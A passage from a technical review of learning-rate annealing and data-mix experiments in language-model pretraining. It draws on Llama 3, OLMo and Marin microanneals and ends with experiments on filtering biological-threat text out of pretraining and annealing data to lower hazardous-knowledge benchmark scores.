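- the loss at the point on the river that the model has reached, where the distance traveled is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far;
- the extra loss from bouncing on the hillsides, which is proportional to the current learning rate.

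A linear anneal travels about half as far along the river as the same number of stable-phase steps, but the loss can fall much faster because the part caused by oscillating between the valley walls disappears. This is why even a control arm with an unchanged data mix improves.

Some of the evidence comes from a 124-million-parameter model. The loss first fell and then rose along the straight line between two checkpoints from the stable phase, as it would if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly between a checkpoint from the start of the decay and one from its end. Dremov and colleagues plotted the loss landscape around their annealing runs and also found a valley, which became less distinct as the model converged.

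The paper also suggests where the valley comes from, using an artificial language of cities and the names of their inhabitants. A city where nearly everyone has the same name corresponds to a flat direction, and a city with many different names to a steep one. The model learned the predictable names during the stable phase, and the decay improved its probabilities for the varied ones. If real models behave like this, a short anneal may be a poor time to teach or withhold facts about viruses and a better time to shift how likely a model is to choose one of several plausible replies. A toy language is not enough evidence to base a safety experiment on, but the prediction can be tested by adding both kinds of text to the same anneal.

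The valley also helps explain why the decay shape matters. Dremov and colleagues averaged the weights of the models from their anneals on reordered data. They define bias as how much worse this average model does than a better reference model, and variance as how much worse the individual models do than their average. Shapes that keep the rate high for longer have more variance, but they also have less bias because they travel further along the river. The two best compromises were the 1 − √x curve and a straight line that starts at 70% of the peak rate. Their learning rates average 33% and 35% of the peak over the anneal, compared with 50% for an ordinary linear decay, so the two shapes travel almost the same distance.

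Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection*, use the same picture of the loss to choose anneal data. They look for texts whose combined gradients are large along the flat directions and small along the steep ones, and report better models as a result. Two documents with the same position in the anneal and the same coefficient can therefore contribute very different amounts.

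### When the decay wastes late data

Several recent experiments vary the data order and the learning-rate schedule together. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank as the decay became longer or ended closer to zero.

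To fix this, they kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last few checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. On four of the more reliable benchmarks, sorting the data lowered scores by 0.8 points under an ordinary WSD schedule but raised them by 1.7 points under a constant rate with simple averaging. Decaying the rate to about a third of its peak also worked. *Puro-2B* (2026) later reported using a constant rate and averaging for the final stretch of training a small model on consumer graphics cards.

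*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) is the most thorough study of how these two schedules interact, with over 250 runs. Its main model has 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate decayed throughout the extra training, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better than saving it all for a pure block at the end. With a constant learning rate and everything else unchanged, the pure block at the end worked better.

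The researchers then varied the start of the decay. In all 19 sweeps, loss on mathematics was lowest when the rate stayed at its peak well after the mathematical data had entered. The best decay took up only the last 10 to 40% of the period with mathematical data. In a standard branched anneal, by contrast, the new text enters when the rate begins to fall. If this result carries over to safety data, the model learns less from the tested text in such an anneal than it could. The experimenter could switch the data in each arm some time before the decay, but each arm would then need more tokens.

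Data at the end of a run can be very effective, provided the learning rate is still high when the model sees it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with the curated data did best of the four, while cosine with the same data did slightly worse than plain cosine. In the report's schedule comparison, the learning rate falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. With those values, the cosine rate has already dropped to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ when the last 10% begins, while the WSD rate is still at its peak.

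Part of the disagreement is over what makes data good. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the best data order for a simple regression model in which high-quality data has less random error. With a constant learning rate and batch size, the high-quality data should come last, because few steps remain to average out late errors. They also find cases where the order makes no difference if the batch size grows in the right way, which reduces noise much as a decaying learning rate does. But a paper on viruses matters to a safety experiment because of the facts in it, and this model does not represent facts that appear in only one source.

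### What this means for an experiment

In all the accounts, text at the very end of a decay to zero has almost no effect, and the anneal's total effect grows with the sum of its learning rates. The accounts differ on the best position for data. Based on AdamW's coefficients alone, it is just before the decay starts. Based on re-evaluation curves, it is often later. The river-valley theory doesn't predict a best position, since it assumes the same kind of data throughout. The curves are the best-supported basis for choosing a position because Bergsma and colleagues tested them by moving real data around, but they measured the loss on code and mathematics, not hazardous knowledge or an assistant's behavior.

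The table shows how the settings change the coefficients. Every row uses λ = 0.1, 4 million tokens per step, and a dose of 500 million tokens spread evenly over the anneal.

| Anneal | Peak rate and shape | Share of branch-point weights | Share of all anneal updates | Share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, linear | 98% | 2% | 0.19% |
| 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, linear | 83% | 17% | 0.17% |
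| 100 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, linear | 69% | 31% | 0.16% |
| 50 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, linear | 91% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, 1 − √x | 88% | 12% | 0.12% |

In the first three rows, the dose falls from 10% of the tokens to 0.5%, but its coefficient hardly changes. By this measure, the number of tokens in the dose matters much more than their share of the mix. Keeping the share at 1% but shortening the anneal from 50 billion tokens to 5 billion reduces the coefficient about ninefold. Halving the peak learning rate roughly halves the coefficient, and an anneal that branches from the middle of a cosine run starts at about half the run's peak rate.

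Position matters even more if the documents come in one block. In the 50-billion-token linear anneal, 500 million tokens fill 125 steps. Their share is 0.31% at the start of the anneal, 0.18% in the middle and 0.002% at the end. A team that appended its documents to the end of the data file and forgot to shuffle would probably find no effect, whatever the documents contained. Spreading them evenly avoids this. With spare compute, the experimenter can measure the effect of position directly by running three extra arms, with the same block in the first tenth of one, the middle tenth of another and the last tenth of the third.

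Anneal length, peak rate and document position all change the measured effect, which is another reason to match them across arms. A report of the experiment should also state them, along with the decay shape, batch size and weight decay, so that readers can tell whether two teams that disagree about the same data ran comparable tests. Adam's running averages matter less, since Bergsma and colleagues found that even large changes to them barely affected the re-evaluation curve.

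The best settings may also differ for a finished assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and found that those trained without decay did better after fine-tuning. They link this to decay leading models into sharper minima, which are narrow low points in the loss landscape that leave less room to adapt. A data effect in the annealed base model may therefore grow or shrink in post-training because of the decay. An experimenter can check this by also fine-tuning two undecayed models, one for each data mix, and seeing whether the difference between the mixes is the same.

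## Judging a data source by annealing on it: Llama 3, OLMo and Marin

Model developers ran branched anneals before safety researchers did. They wanted to know whether a particular collection of text, such as a few billion tokens of mathematics, was worth adding to the training data. Training a small model from scratch takes less compute than repeating a full run, but it often can't answer this question, because a small model fails hard mathematics problems with or without the new text.

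In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens and changed the data mix for the last part of training. They upsampled specialised sources, giving them a larger share of the mix at the expense of general web text. This raised scores by up to about 7 points on MMLU, 8 on GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems) and 6 on HumanEval, compared with keeping the original mix to the end. They tried upsampling for the last 5% to 30% of the run and found that 10 to 20% gave the best compromise between these tests and general language ability.

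They also measured what each source contributed by leaving sources out of the last stretch of training and comparing the results. This takes about a tenth of the compute of full runs. Leaving a source out measures what it adds on top of all the others. If two collections of mathematics cover the same material, dropping either one changes little, even though dropping both would hurt performance. Similarly, removing virology papers from an anneal can change little if the textbooks that summarise them are left in.

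### Meta's test for new datasets

Meta adopted the idea for Llama 3, a family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which cites Blakeney and colleagues, describes the method. To test a dataset, Meta took the 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The new dataset made up 30% of the mix (12 billion tokens), and the default data made up the rest.

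Before it used annealing to judge datasets, Meta chose its data mixes mainly through scaling-law experiments, which train several small models on a mix and extrapolate to a large one. Meta judged annealing more efficient than repeating those experiments for every small dataset. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one anneal takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.005% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to pretrain the largest model. Annealing also makes the effect of a small dataset measurable. A billion tokens is only 0.006% of a 15.6-trillion-token corpus, where its effect would be too small to distinguish from noise.

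At 30% weight in a 40-billion-token run, though, a dataset of a billion tokens has to be repeated twelve times. Repetition isn't necessarily harmful. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from Ai2, describes ordinary pretraining runs with limited data in which repeating the best text worked better than using everything once. In one version, the developers discarded the bottom 40% of the web text and used the top 5% seven times. But a dataset that helps when repeated twelve times in 40 billion tokens may have no noticeable effect when it appears once in 15 trillion.

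The new data also replaces part of the default mix, which affects what the test measures. Meta's final pretraining mix had 25% mathematics and reasoning. If the default mix for these tests had the same share, an unchanged anneal would contain 10 billion tokens of mathematics. Adding a new mathematics dataset at 30% would raise the total to 19 billion, with 12 billion from the new dataset and 7 billion from the remaining 28 billion default tokens. A better score could mean that the new dataset is good, or only that the model benefits from nearly twice as much mathematics from any source. An extra arm that gave the 30% share to mathematics Meta already had would distinguish these explanations.

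*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't say whether Meta ran such an arm. Its account of the method gives no number of seeds, no scores for individual datasets and no example involving safety data. The paper describes filters for websites likely to contain unsafe content but reports no anneal that measured the filters' effect. Other teams could copy the recipe from this account but couldn't learn how often a dataset that passed the test went on to help the largest model.

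*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) sorted training examples by when a reference run had learned them. It then resumed training for 10,000 steps from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, each time shifting ten percentage points of the sampling probability to one group of examples. Later checkpoints benefited most from examples that the reference run had learned later, and some examples helped no more than noise when the model was at the wrong stage. These runs continued training without an anneal, but they suggest that branching halfway through training may undervalue difficult text. Specialised virology is probably difficult in this way, so a removal experiment from a halfway checkpoint could miss an effect that would appear near the end of training.

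### Why the 405-billion-parameter model gained nothing

In another experiment, Meta included the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, in the annealing data. These questions resemble the ones in the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, though Meta doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The 405-billion-parameter model barely improved.

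Meta took this as a sign that the larger model already reasons well and learns well from examples in its prompt, so it doesn't need training on similar questions. Meta kept benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for the released models so that their scores would measure how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

Bergsma and colleagues, who developed the re-evaluation curves that show which training text a finished model has retained, have another explanation. Meta writes that in the final anneal it lowered the largest model's learning rate to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is about three optimizer steps at 16 million tokens per batch. By then the rate had already fallen from a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rates of the three steps add up to about a seventieth of the peak rate. A model of any size would retain almost nothing from data seen under those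 conditions.

This reply uses the printed figure of 40 million tokens, which may be a misprint. Meta used 40 billion tokens for its tests of new datasets. Meta also says it upsampled high-quality sources during the final anneal and averaged checkpoints from it, which would be a surprising amount of effort for three steps. With 40 billion tokens, the anneal would have had 2,500 steps. Even then, the learning rates of those steps would add up to only about 12 steps at the peak learning rate, in a run of over a million steps. Correcting the figure would therefore remove the striking part of the argument, but much of the rest would still hold.

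The reply is weaker because the experiment with benchmark questions can't have been the final anneal, which excluded those questions. Meta doesn't report the experiment's length or starting learning rate. If it branched from an earlier checkpoint, where the learning rate was higher, the model had a real chance to learn from the questions, and Meta's explanation is more plausible.

The largest model may also have had little room to improve on GSM8K. After post-training it scored 96.8%, compared with 84.5% for the smallest. The base models that Meta annealed probably scored lower, but a high starting score could still explain part of the result. This explanation is weaker for MATH, where the largest model scored only 73.8% even after post-training.

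Meta could test Bergsma and colleagues' explanation with little compute by annealing the small model on the benchmark questions for three steps, starting from 1% of its peak learning rate. If the 24% gain disappears, the large model's result isn't evidence about the effect of model size. Until someone runs this test, that result is weak evidence that large models are insensitive to their annealing data, and it shouldn't reassure or discourage anyone who plans to change the safety data in a large model's anneal.

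### Microanneals and integration tests at Ai2

Ai2 ran smaller anneals, and many more of them. It called them microanneals, a name still in use. For OLMo 2, the developers mixed each source they were testing with an equal amount of ordinary data, so the source made up 50% of the mix, compared with 30% in Meta's. For Olmo 3, a standard microanneal used 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion of web text, and the developers compared it with an anneal on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

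The Olmo 3 team assessed 25 sources of mathematics in this way, with more than 80 microanneals. *Olmo 3* credits one set of new text with gains of 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K. At 10 billion tokens each, 80 microanneals use 800 billion tokens, eight times the 100 billion the team used to anneal on its final mix, which is feasible for a developer that plans to pretrain on trillions.

If none of 80 sources had any effect, about four would still pass a test at the 5% level. A 13-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but a one-point win may be. Even real gains tend to be overestimated for the winning sources, because a source is more likely to come out on top when random error raises its score.

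The number of test questions also limits precision. When Ai2 chose annealing mixes for OLMo 2, it scored them on 200 GSM8K questions and kept the rest unseen for a final check. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a source that greatly improves a model's arithmetic, but it would miss most effects of the size that safety researchers look for when they check whether a filter has damaged general knowledge.

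One of the sources for OLMo 2 was TinyGSM, a synthetic collection of word problems whose solutions are short computer programs. Ai2's first microanneal used the solutions in that form and didn't improve the model's GSM8K score. After a language model rewrote the solutions in plain language, the same problems raised the score steeply, and Ai2 included the rewritten version in the final mix. The first microanneal was therefore not enough to rule out the problems themselves as useful training data.

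The final mix for OLMo 2, Dolmino, combines five high-quality general sources with a mathematics collection of 10.7 billion tokens, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Ai2 drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from the mix for models of different sizes. The mathematics collection includes the GSM8K training questions, which Meta had excluded. These questions make up only 2.7 million tokens, but a rise in GSM8K scores after this anneal partly reflects practice on similar questions. A test with a different style of question would measure mathematical ability more fairly.

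A source that does well in its microanneal may be less useful in the final mix. It supplies half the tokens in a microanneal, with web text supplying the rest, but its share of the final mix may be 2%, and several other mathematics sources may already have taught the model the same things. The Olmo 3 developers therefore combined the promising sources into candidate mixes and ran integration tests, in which they annealed a model on a whole mix for 100 billion tokens.

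They also briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to see how they would do as assistants. A data mix can improve a base model's scores without making it a better starting point for post-training. Marin's retrospective on an 8-billion-parameter model describes a related problem. The first annealed version did reasonably well as a base model but responded poorly to fine-tuning. The team suspected that the final learning rate, a tenth of the peak, was too high. When they lowered it by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens, the fine-tuned model improved.

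That result is hard to reconcile with Yano and colleagues' finding that models trained without any decay do better after fine-tuning. Marin's result is weaker evidence, because the extra training also included more data and the team didn't run it as a controlled comparison. But the disagreement is a good reason to fine-tune every arm of a safety experiment in which the schedule might interact with the data.

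### Marin's sources, alone and together

Marin has published more of its failures than Ai2 and Meta, which mostly report what worked, and those failures are more useful for judging the method. Its microanneals used Meta's proportions of 70% ordinary pretraining text and 30% text from the source being tested. The sources were ones most people would call high quality, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers.

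As expected, these sources lowered the model's prediction error on similar text. On benchmark tasks, none of them beat the control arm, which kept the pretraining mix unchanged. The team thinks models learn to use the sample questions in a benchmark prompt by training on quizzes and other lists of questions with answers, which are common on the wider web. Encyclopedia articles contain few such lists, so replacing 30% of the web text with them gives the model less practice.

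The team then added FLAN, Google's large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The results depended on the combination:

| Pretraining mix | High-quality source | FLAN | Result on benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Control |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | No improvement |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | Below the control |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | Best result |

The last mix did better than the control, so the effects of the sources don't simply add up in proportion to their shares. If they did, this mix would have scored halfway between the two above it, which is no better than the control. Either the two kinds of text help each other, or a little FLAN is good and 30% is too much. An arm with 15% FLAN and no high-quality source would help to distinguish these explanations.

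Marin ran an arm like that in *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, a log of anneals from one checkpoint of the same model. On the science subjects of MMLU, the mixes with FLAN did worse on average than those without it. This suggests the gain came from the combination, although science questions are a much narrower test than the tasks in the first comparison.

Testing one source at a time would have led the team to reject both FLAN and the high-quality text. The same could happen with safety data. For example, stories about well-behaved AI systems might have no effect in an anneal without conversations, but a clear effect once the mix includes conversations from which the model learns to answer as an assistant.

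The team's first full cooldown, over a trillion tokens, used a different kind of mix from the one in which it had tested the sources. Nearly every source had beaten the control when the mix included 15% FLAN, so the team put all of those sources into the cooldown. It left out FLAN itself because the developers were suspicious of its repetitive templates. The model scored 65.3% on MMLU afterwards, but there was no control arm at that scale, so nobody can say whether leaving out FLAN made a difference.

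The Marin team also left most of Ai2's mathematics collection out of that cooldown because it was suspicious of synthetic text, and it calls this a mistake. When the team later added the collection in a short extra run at a low learning rate, the model's GSM8K score rose from 50.9% to 61.1% and its MATH score from 18.4% to 21.1%. Adding FLAN in the same kind of run left the MMLU score almost unchanged. FLAN made up 3% of the mix in the last cooldown, which covered 1.34 trillion tokens.

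A failed test didn't always keep a source out, either. Marin converted Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the question-and-answer site StackExchange to Markdown, a simple notation that preserves tables, headings and formulas. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* records the same conclusion for all three cooldown tests: "No major improvement compared to control." The developers still made the three collections 7% of the last cooldown, because they wanted a model that handles Markdown well in use and their benchmarks didn't measure that. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how easily a null result can come from the choice of test.

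Comparing whole mixes, as Marin did in *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, avoids some of these problems. But the later arms of that experiment add Dolmino first and Marin's other candidates second, and the order affects how much each group appears to help. If both groups contain scientific papers, the benefit of those papers is attributed to the group added first. A further arm, with only the second group added to Nvidia's Nemotron data, would show how much the two groups overlap.

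The final cooldown of the 8-billion-parameter model used a mix much like the fourth arm's, with 70% Nemotron text and 30% from Dolmino, Marin's own collections and a few others. The model averaged 66.6% over 19 tests, compared with 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. Marin warns that many of the test questions had leaked into the training data of all these models. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the cooldown, since everything before it differed between the models.

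### When an anneal teaches a format

An anneal can raise a test score by teaching the model facts or by making it better at the kind of question in the test. Marin's science experiment partly separates these two effects. The team took web pages selected for relevance to MMLU's science subjects and had some rewritten as questions and answers. It then ran anneals of 50 billion tokens in which the original pages, the rewritten ones, or both made up 30% of the mix.

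The two mixes that contained rewritten text scored highest, about two points above the control. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* also compares them with an anneal of 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of which came from science pages in their original form. That anneal performed about as well as the rewritten version did with 15 billion tokens of science. Raising the share of science text from 30% to 40% helped only slightly.

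Since the rewritten pages should contain much the same facts as the originals, the extra gain probably comes from their form. The model may have learned how to answer test questions, or it may have absorbed the facts more easily because the text stated each one as a clear answer. Only the first would be an artefact of the test. The log lists one run per mix, so a gap of two points could partly be noise.

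A medical experiment shows the difference between test scores and wider knowledge more clearly. In Marin's *Medical Data Anneal*, the team annealed on about 500 million distinct tokens of medical questions and answers, each repeated four times. Scores on the related MMLU subjects rose sharply:

| MMLU subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High school biology | 67.4% | 81.6% |
| Professional medicine | 55% | 79% |
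| College medicine | 54% | 62% |
| College biology | 74% | 77% |
| Medical genetics | 59% | 70% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 63% |
| Average | 59.9% | 72.1% |

The model also got better at predicting held-out questions from the same medical collections. But it was hardly better at predicting biomedical abstracts and full papers in two other collections. If it had learned a lot of medicine, we would expect some improvement there. The team suggested that the data had steered the model towards multiple-choice questions, or that such questions contain little medical knowledge that the model lacked.

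The team thought leaked test questions were the most likely explanation for the scores, and searched the training data for ten-word sequences that also appear in MMLU. One collection had an overlap of 19.5%, including whole patient descriptions. Another had an overlap of 1%, mostly from stock phrases such as requests for the most appropriate next step. After the team removed the contaminated text and annealed again, the average was 60.3%, almost the same as at the start.

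Marin reports that every subject still did very well except biology, which collapsed for unknown reasons, so the low average doesn't show that the whole gain came from cheating. If the four medical subjects had kept their full gains, the two biology subjects would have had to average about 44% to bring the overall average down to 60.3%. Medical text shouldn't make a model that much worse at high school biology. Something may have gone wrong in the run or the scoring, and until someone repeats the experiment, the 60.3% average is a poor summary of what the model learned from the clean data.

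In a later Marin anneal, leaked test questions lowered the score. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes a cooldown of about a trillion tokens that accidentally included the GSM8K test questions with their answers. The model then scored 54.7% on the standard version of GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest competing model. It did much better with a differently formatted prompt.

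The leaked copies of the questions didn't have the small calculation tags that appear in the standard prompt's worked examples. After training on these copies, the model assigned the tags very low probability, and this seems to have disrupted its answers. A team that looked only at the standard score would have concluded that the anneal had damaged the model's arithmetic.

The developers returned to the same checkpoint and reran the cooldown with cleaner mathematics data. GSM8K rose to 69.1% and HumanEval from 29.3% to 42.7%. They also replaced the shuffling method and added Python code partway through, so the two runs aren't a controlled comparison of the mathematics data. The old shuffling method had let related documents bunch together, and near the end of the first cooldown the training loss had shifted abruptly while the held-out loss stayed steady.

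Prediction error on held-out text can mislead in the same way as a test score. During the early training of its smaller model, Marin regularly lowered the learning rate for a short period to check progress. When it doubled the length of these periods, the error fell on most kinds of text but rose on posts from 4chan, the "manosphere" (misogynist online communities) and a hundred Reddit forums. This could mislead a safety researcher into thinking that a longer decay makes a model worse at imitating toxic writing.

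The cause was a space character at the end of some evaluation texts. The training text never ended with one, and after the longer decay the model was more confident that no space should follow. Comparing against a control arm wouldn't remove an error like this if the new data changed the model's sensitivity to the stray space. Checking which tokens account for the difference takes a few minutes and would have exposed the error.

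### Using the method on safety data

None of the Meta, Ai2 and Marin microanneals in this section tested safety data. The teams wanted to improve mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and the list in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* has the same emphasis. The closest published experiments are the 50-billion-token stages in O'Brien and Tice, each of which tested a filter or a set of documents that the researchers had already chosen. Neither included a screening step, in which a team tries many candidates briefly before choosing one.

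Comparing versions of alignment documents with microanneals would take little compute. A team with ten versions, written by different language models or in different genres, could run a microanneal of 10 billion tokens on each. With two control runs of the same length, the total would be 120 billion tokens, a little more than two anneals of the length Tice and colleagues used. The team could then run longer anneals, with several seeds, on the two or three most promising versions.

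Doses need more thought for safety data than for mathematics. Stories about AI systems would probably change almost any model if they made up 50% of the mix, and the team would learn little about the effect of the 1% it could realistically include in an anneal. Microanneals at 1%, 5% and 25% would show whether a version that performs better at a high dose also does so at a low one. When the experiment removes hazardous text, the amount already in the mix sets the dose. That amount may be far too small to have a measurable effect in 10 billion tokens, so an arm with extra hazardous text is especially useful.

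To separate the effects of content and format, the team can write each alignment document and each neutral document both as prose and as questions and answers, then train one arm on each of the four combinations. If the models trained on questions and answers behave better whatever the subject, the format is responsible. The evaluation should also use both forms, because a model trained on multiple-choice questions about AI conduct may do very well on a multiple-choice safety test and behave no differently in an open-ended conversation.

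For hazardous knowledge, Marin's medical anneal suggests also measuring prediction error on papers from a source that none of the arms trained on. WMDP-Bio, a common benchmark of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biology, is multiple-choice. If a filter removes many quizzes along with the virology, the model's WMDP-Bio score may fall because it has had less practice with such questions, even though it predicts virology papers as well as before.

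## Removing hazardous text from the anneal

A removal anneal usually starts from a model already trained on plenty of virology, so it measures only what the papers removed from the anneal would have added. A model never trained on virology might have far less knowledge of the subject than the model from either the control arm or the removal arm.

Suppose the control arm answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly and the removal arm answers 39%. Removing virology papers from the anneal lowered accuracy by one point. That difference could understate the effect of virology papers across all of training, because a model that had never seen one might score 25%, the same as guessing.

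The one-point difference is still useful to a developer who discovers late in a run that the corpus contains too much virology and wants to know whether cleaning the remaining data would help. To see what happens when a model never reads the papers, the experimenter also has to filter the data used before the branch point, as O'Brien and colleagues did for *Deep Ignorance*.

### The filters and the grid of models

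The team built its blocklist from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from the papers, then discarded those it classified as irrelevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers. The blocklist filter removes any document that contains two or more of these terms. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

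The two-stage filter sends flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The filter uses a strict cut-off, removing a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the anneal data, the blocklist filter removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 2.02%, so the amount of text treated as hazardous depends heavily on the cut-off.

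The blocklist filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, compared with 8 million from the anneal. The anneal had 9% of the tokens but nearly a fifth of the flagged documents, although its documents were less than half as long on average. The team had included a lot of scientific text in the anneal, with 23% of its tokens coming from academic papers, so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for the filters to make a visible difference. An ordinary anneal would probably contain less hazardous text.

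The grid covers every combination of the two filters in pretraining and annealing, plus an unfiltered baseline. Both hazard tests are versions of WMDP-Bio, and guessing scores about 25% on each. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Anneal filter | Hazard, multiple choice | Hazard, cloze | Hazard average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
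| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

Filtering both the pretraining and anneal data lowers the hazard average by about nine or ten points. The released models include only one pre-anneal checkpoint for each pretraining filter, which implies that anneals with the same pretraining filter branched from the same weights. The grid therefore contains two branched experiments, each comparing two anneal filters.

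Switching the anneal to the weaker two-stage filter raises the hazard average by 0.48 points when the anneal starts from the blocklist-filtered checkpoint, and lowers it by 0.47 when it starts from the other checkpoint. There is no consistent effect, and both differences are smaller than the gap between the paper's two scores for the model with the blocklist filter in both stages, which gets 35.37% on the multiple-choice test in the grid and 34.68% elsewhere. With one run per cell, the experiment couldn't have detected such a small effect. Even if repeat anneals had a standard deviation of only half a point, detecting a half-point difference would take 16 seeds per arm.

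Starting from either checkpoint, the two-stage anneal lowers the multiple-choice score (by 1.38 and 1.50 points) and raises the cloze score (by 2.33 and 0.55 points), a pattern that the average hides. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce all four differences. Still, a team that repeats the experiment should report the two tests separately.

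The effect on general knowledge looks more consistent, with gains of 2.35 points from one checkpoint and 1.15 from the other, though roughly two thirds of each gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are erratic, with the unfiltered baseline getting 47.08% in the grid and 51.87% elsewhere in the paper. On the other three tests, the average gains are only 0.88 and 0.55 points.

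Even if the gain is real, it may come from the replacement text. The two-stage filter replaced the documents it removed with cleared scientific ones, whereas the blocklist filter removed every flagged document, including harmless ones. The two-stage anneals therefore contained more science. A third arm that used two-stage filtering but substituted ordinary web text would show how much of the gain came from the scientific replacements.

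The hazard comparison was unlikely to find much difference between the two anneal filters. They treat a document differently only if it contains blocklist terms and the classifier labels it harmless. If the classifier works, these documents teach little about biological threats, so keeping them should have little effect. The null result is mild evidence that the classifier works. It doesn't show whether hazardous text in an anneal matters, because none of the filtered models had an unfiltered anneal.

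### The two missing runs

Every model in the grid had filtered data in both pretraining and the anneal or in neither, so the results don't show how much each stage contributed to the drop from 39.66% to 29.90%. Two more anneals would make it possible to separate the two contributions.

One run would start from the unfiltered checkpoint and use blocklist-filtered data, as in an ordinary removal anneal. If the model still scored about 39%, filtering the anneal alone would be nearly useless as a safeguard, and a null result from such an experiment would not count against filtering the whole corpus. If the score fell to 33%, a developer could cheaply reduce what a nearly finished model can readily answer. The effect might be smaller in a normal anneal, because this one starts with a sharp rise in the learning rate, which may cause extra forgetting.

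The other run would start from the blocklist-filtered checkpoint and anneal on unfiltered data, so that the model trains on most of the hazardous text for the first time in the last 50 billion tokens. A score near 39% would be a warning to developers who filter their web data carefully and then anneal on an unchecked collection of scientific papers. If the score were near 30%, they could worry less about a few hazardous documents getting into the anneal.

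Together, the two runs would also show whether the effects of filtering the two stages are additive. Suppose the model with the filtered anneal scored 37% and the one with filtered pretraining scored 34%. Removing the flagged text from the anneal would then change the score by 2.7 points after unfiltered pretraining and 4.1 after filtered pretraining. A larger effect after filtered pretraining would make sense if the papers in the anneal mostly repeat what earlier ones taught. An experimenter who ran only the removal anneal after unfiltered pretraining would then underestimate how much the anneal data matters for a model with filtered pretraining.

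O'Brien and colleagues have released both checkpoints, the anneal mix and the filtering code, so an outside team could run the missing anneals. Each anneal would take about 1,400 processor hours, or $2,500 at the hourly price that Tice and colleagues assumed. Running each missing anneal with three seeds would cost about $15,000 in total, but the comparison would also need repeats of the two existing anneals.

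Nobody appears to have published either run. In the closest experiment, *TheBioCollection* (2026) took the pre-anneal checkpoint of Gravity-16B-A3B, a 16-billion-parameter model, and trained it on a large biology corpus mixed with general scientific and web text. It chose this checkpoint partly because the pretraining data contained no biological corpus, which makes the experiment resemble filtered pretraining with an unfiltered anneal. But the checkpoint could still have learned a good deal of biology from ordinary web pages. The paper also compared the trained model with the checkpoint itself, not with an anneal on other text, so any gain includes the benefit of the learning-rate decay.

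*Bergson* (2026), a report on software for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, reuses the Deep Ignorance model trained with the blocklist filter in both stages. The researchers fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% from the threat-related papers and 15% from the anneal mix, then estimated how much each token had helped the model on the hazard questions. Filtering tokens using these estimates raised the model's error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. If a few tokens matter this much in an anneal too, the share of documents removed is a poor measure of the dose, because two filters that each remove 5% of documents can have very different effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for removing short passages instead of whole documents, since removing a whole document to get rid of a short passage also discards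 a lot of harmless text.

### Guessing on WMDP-Bio

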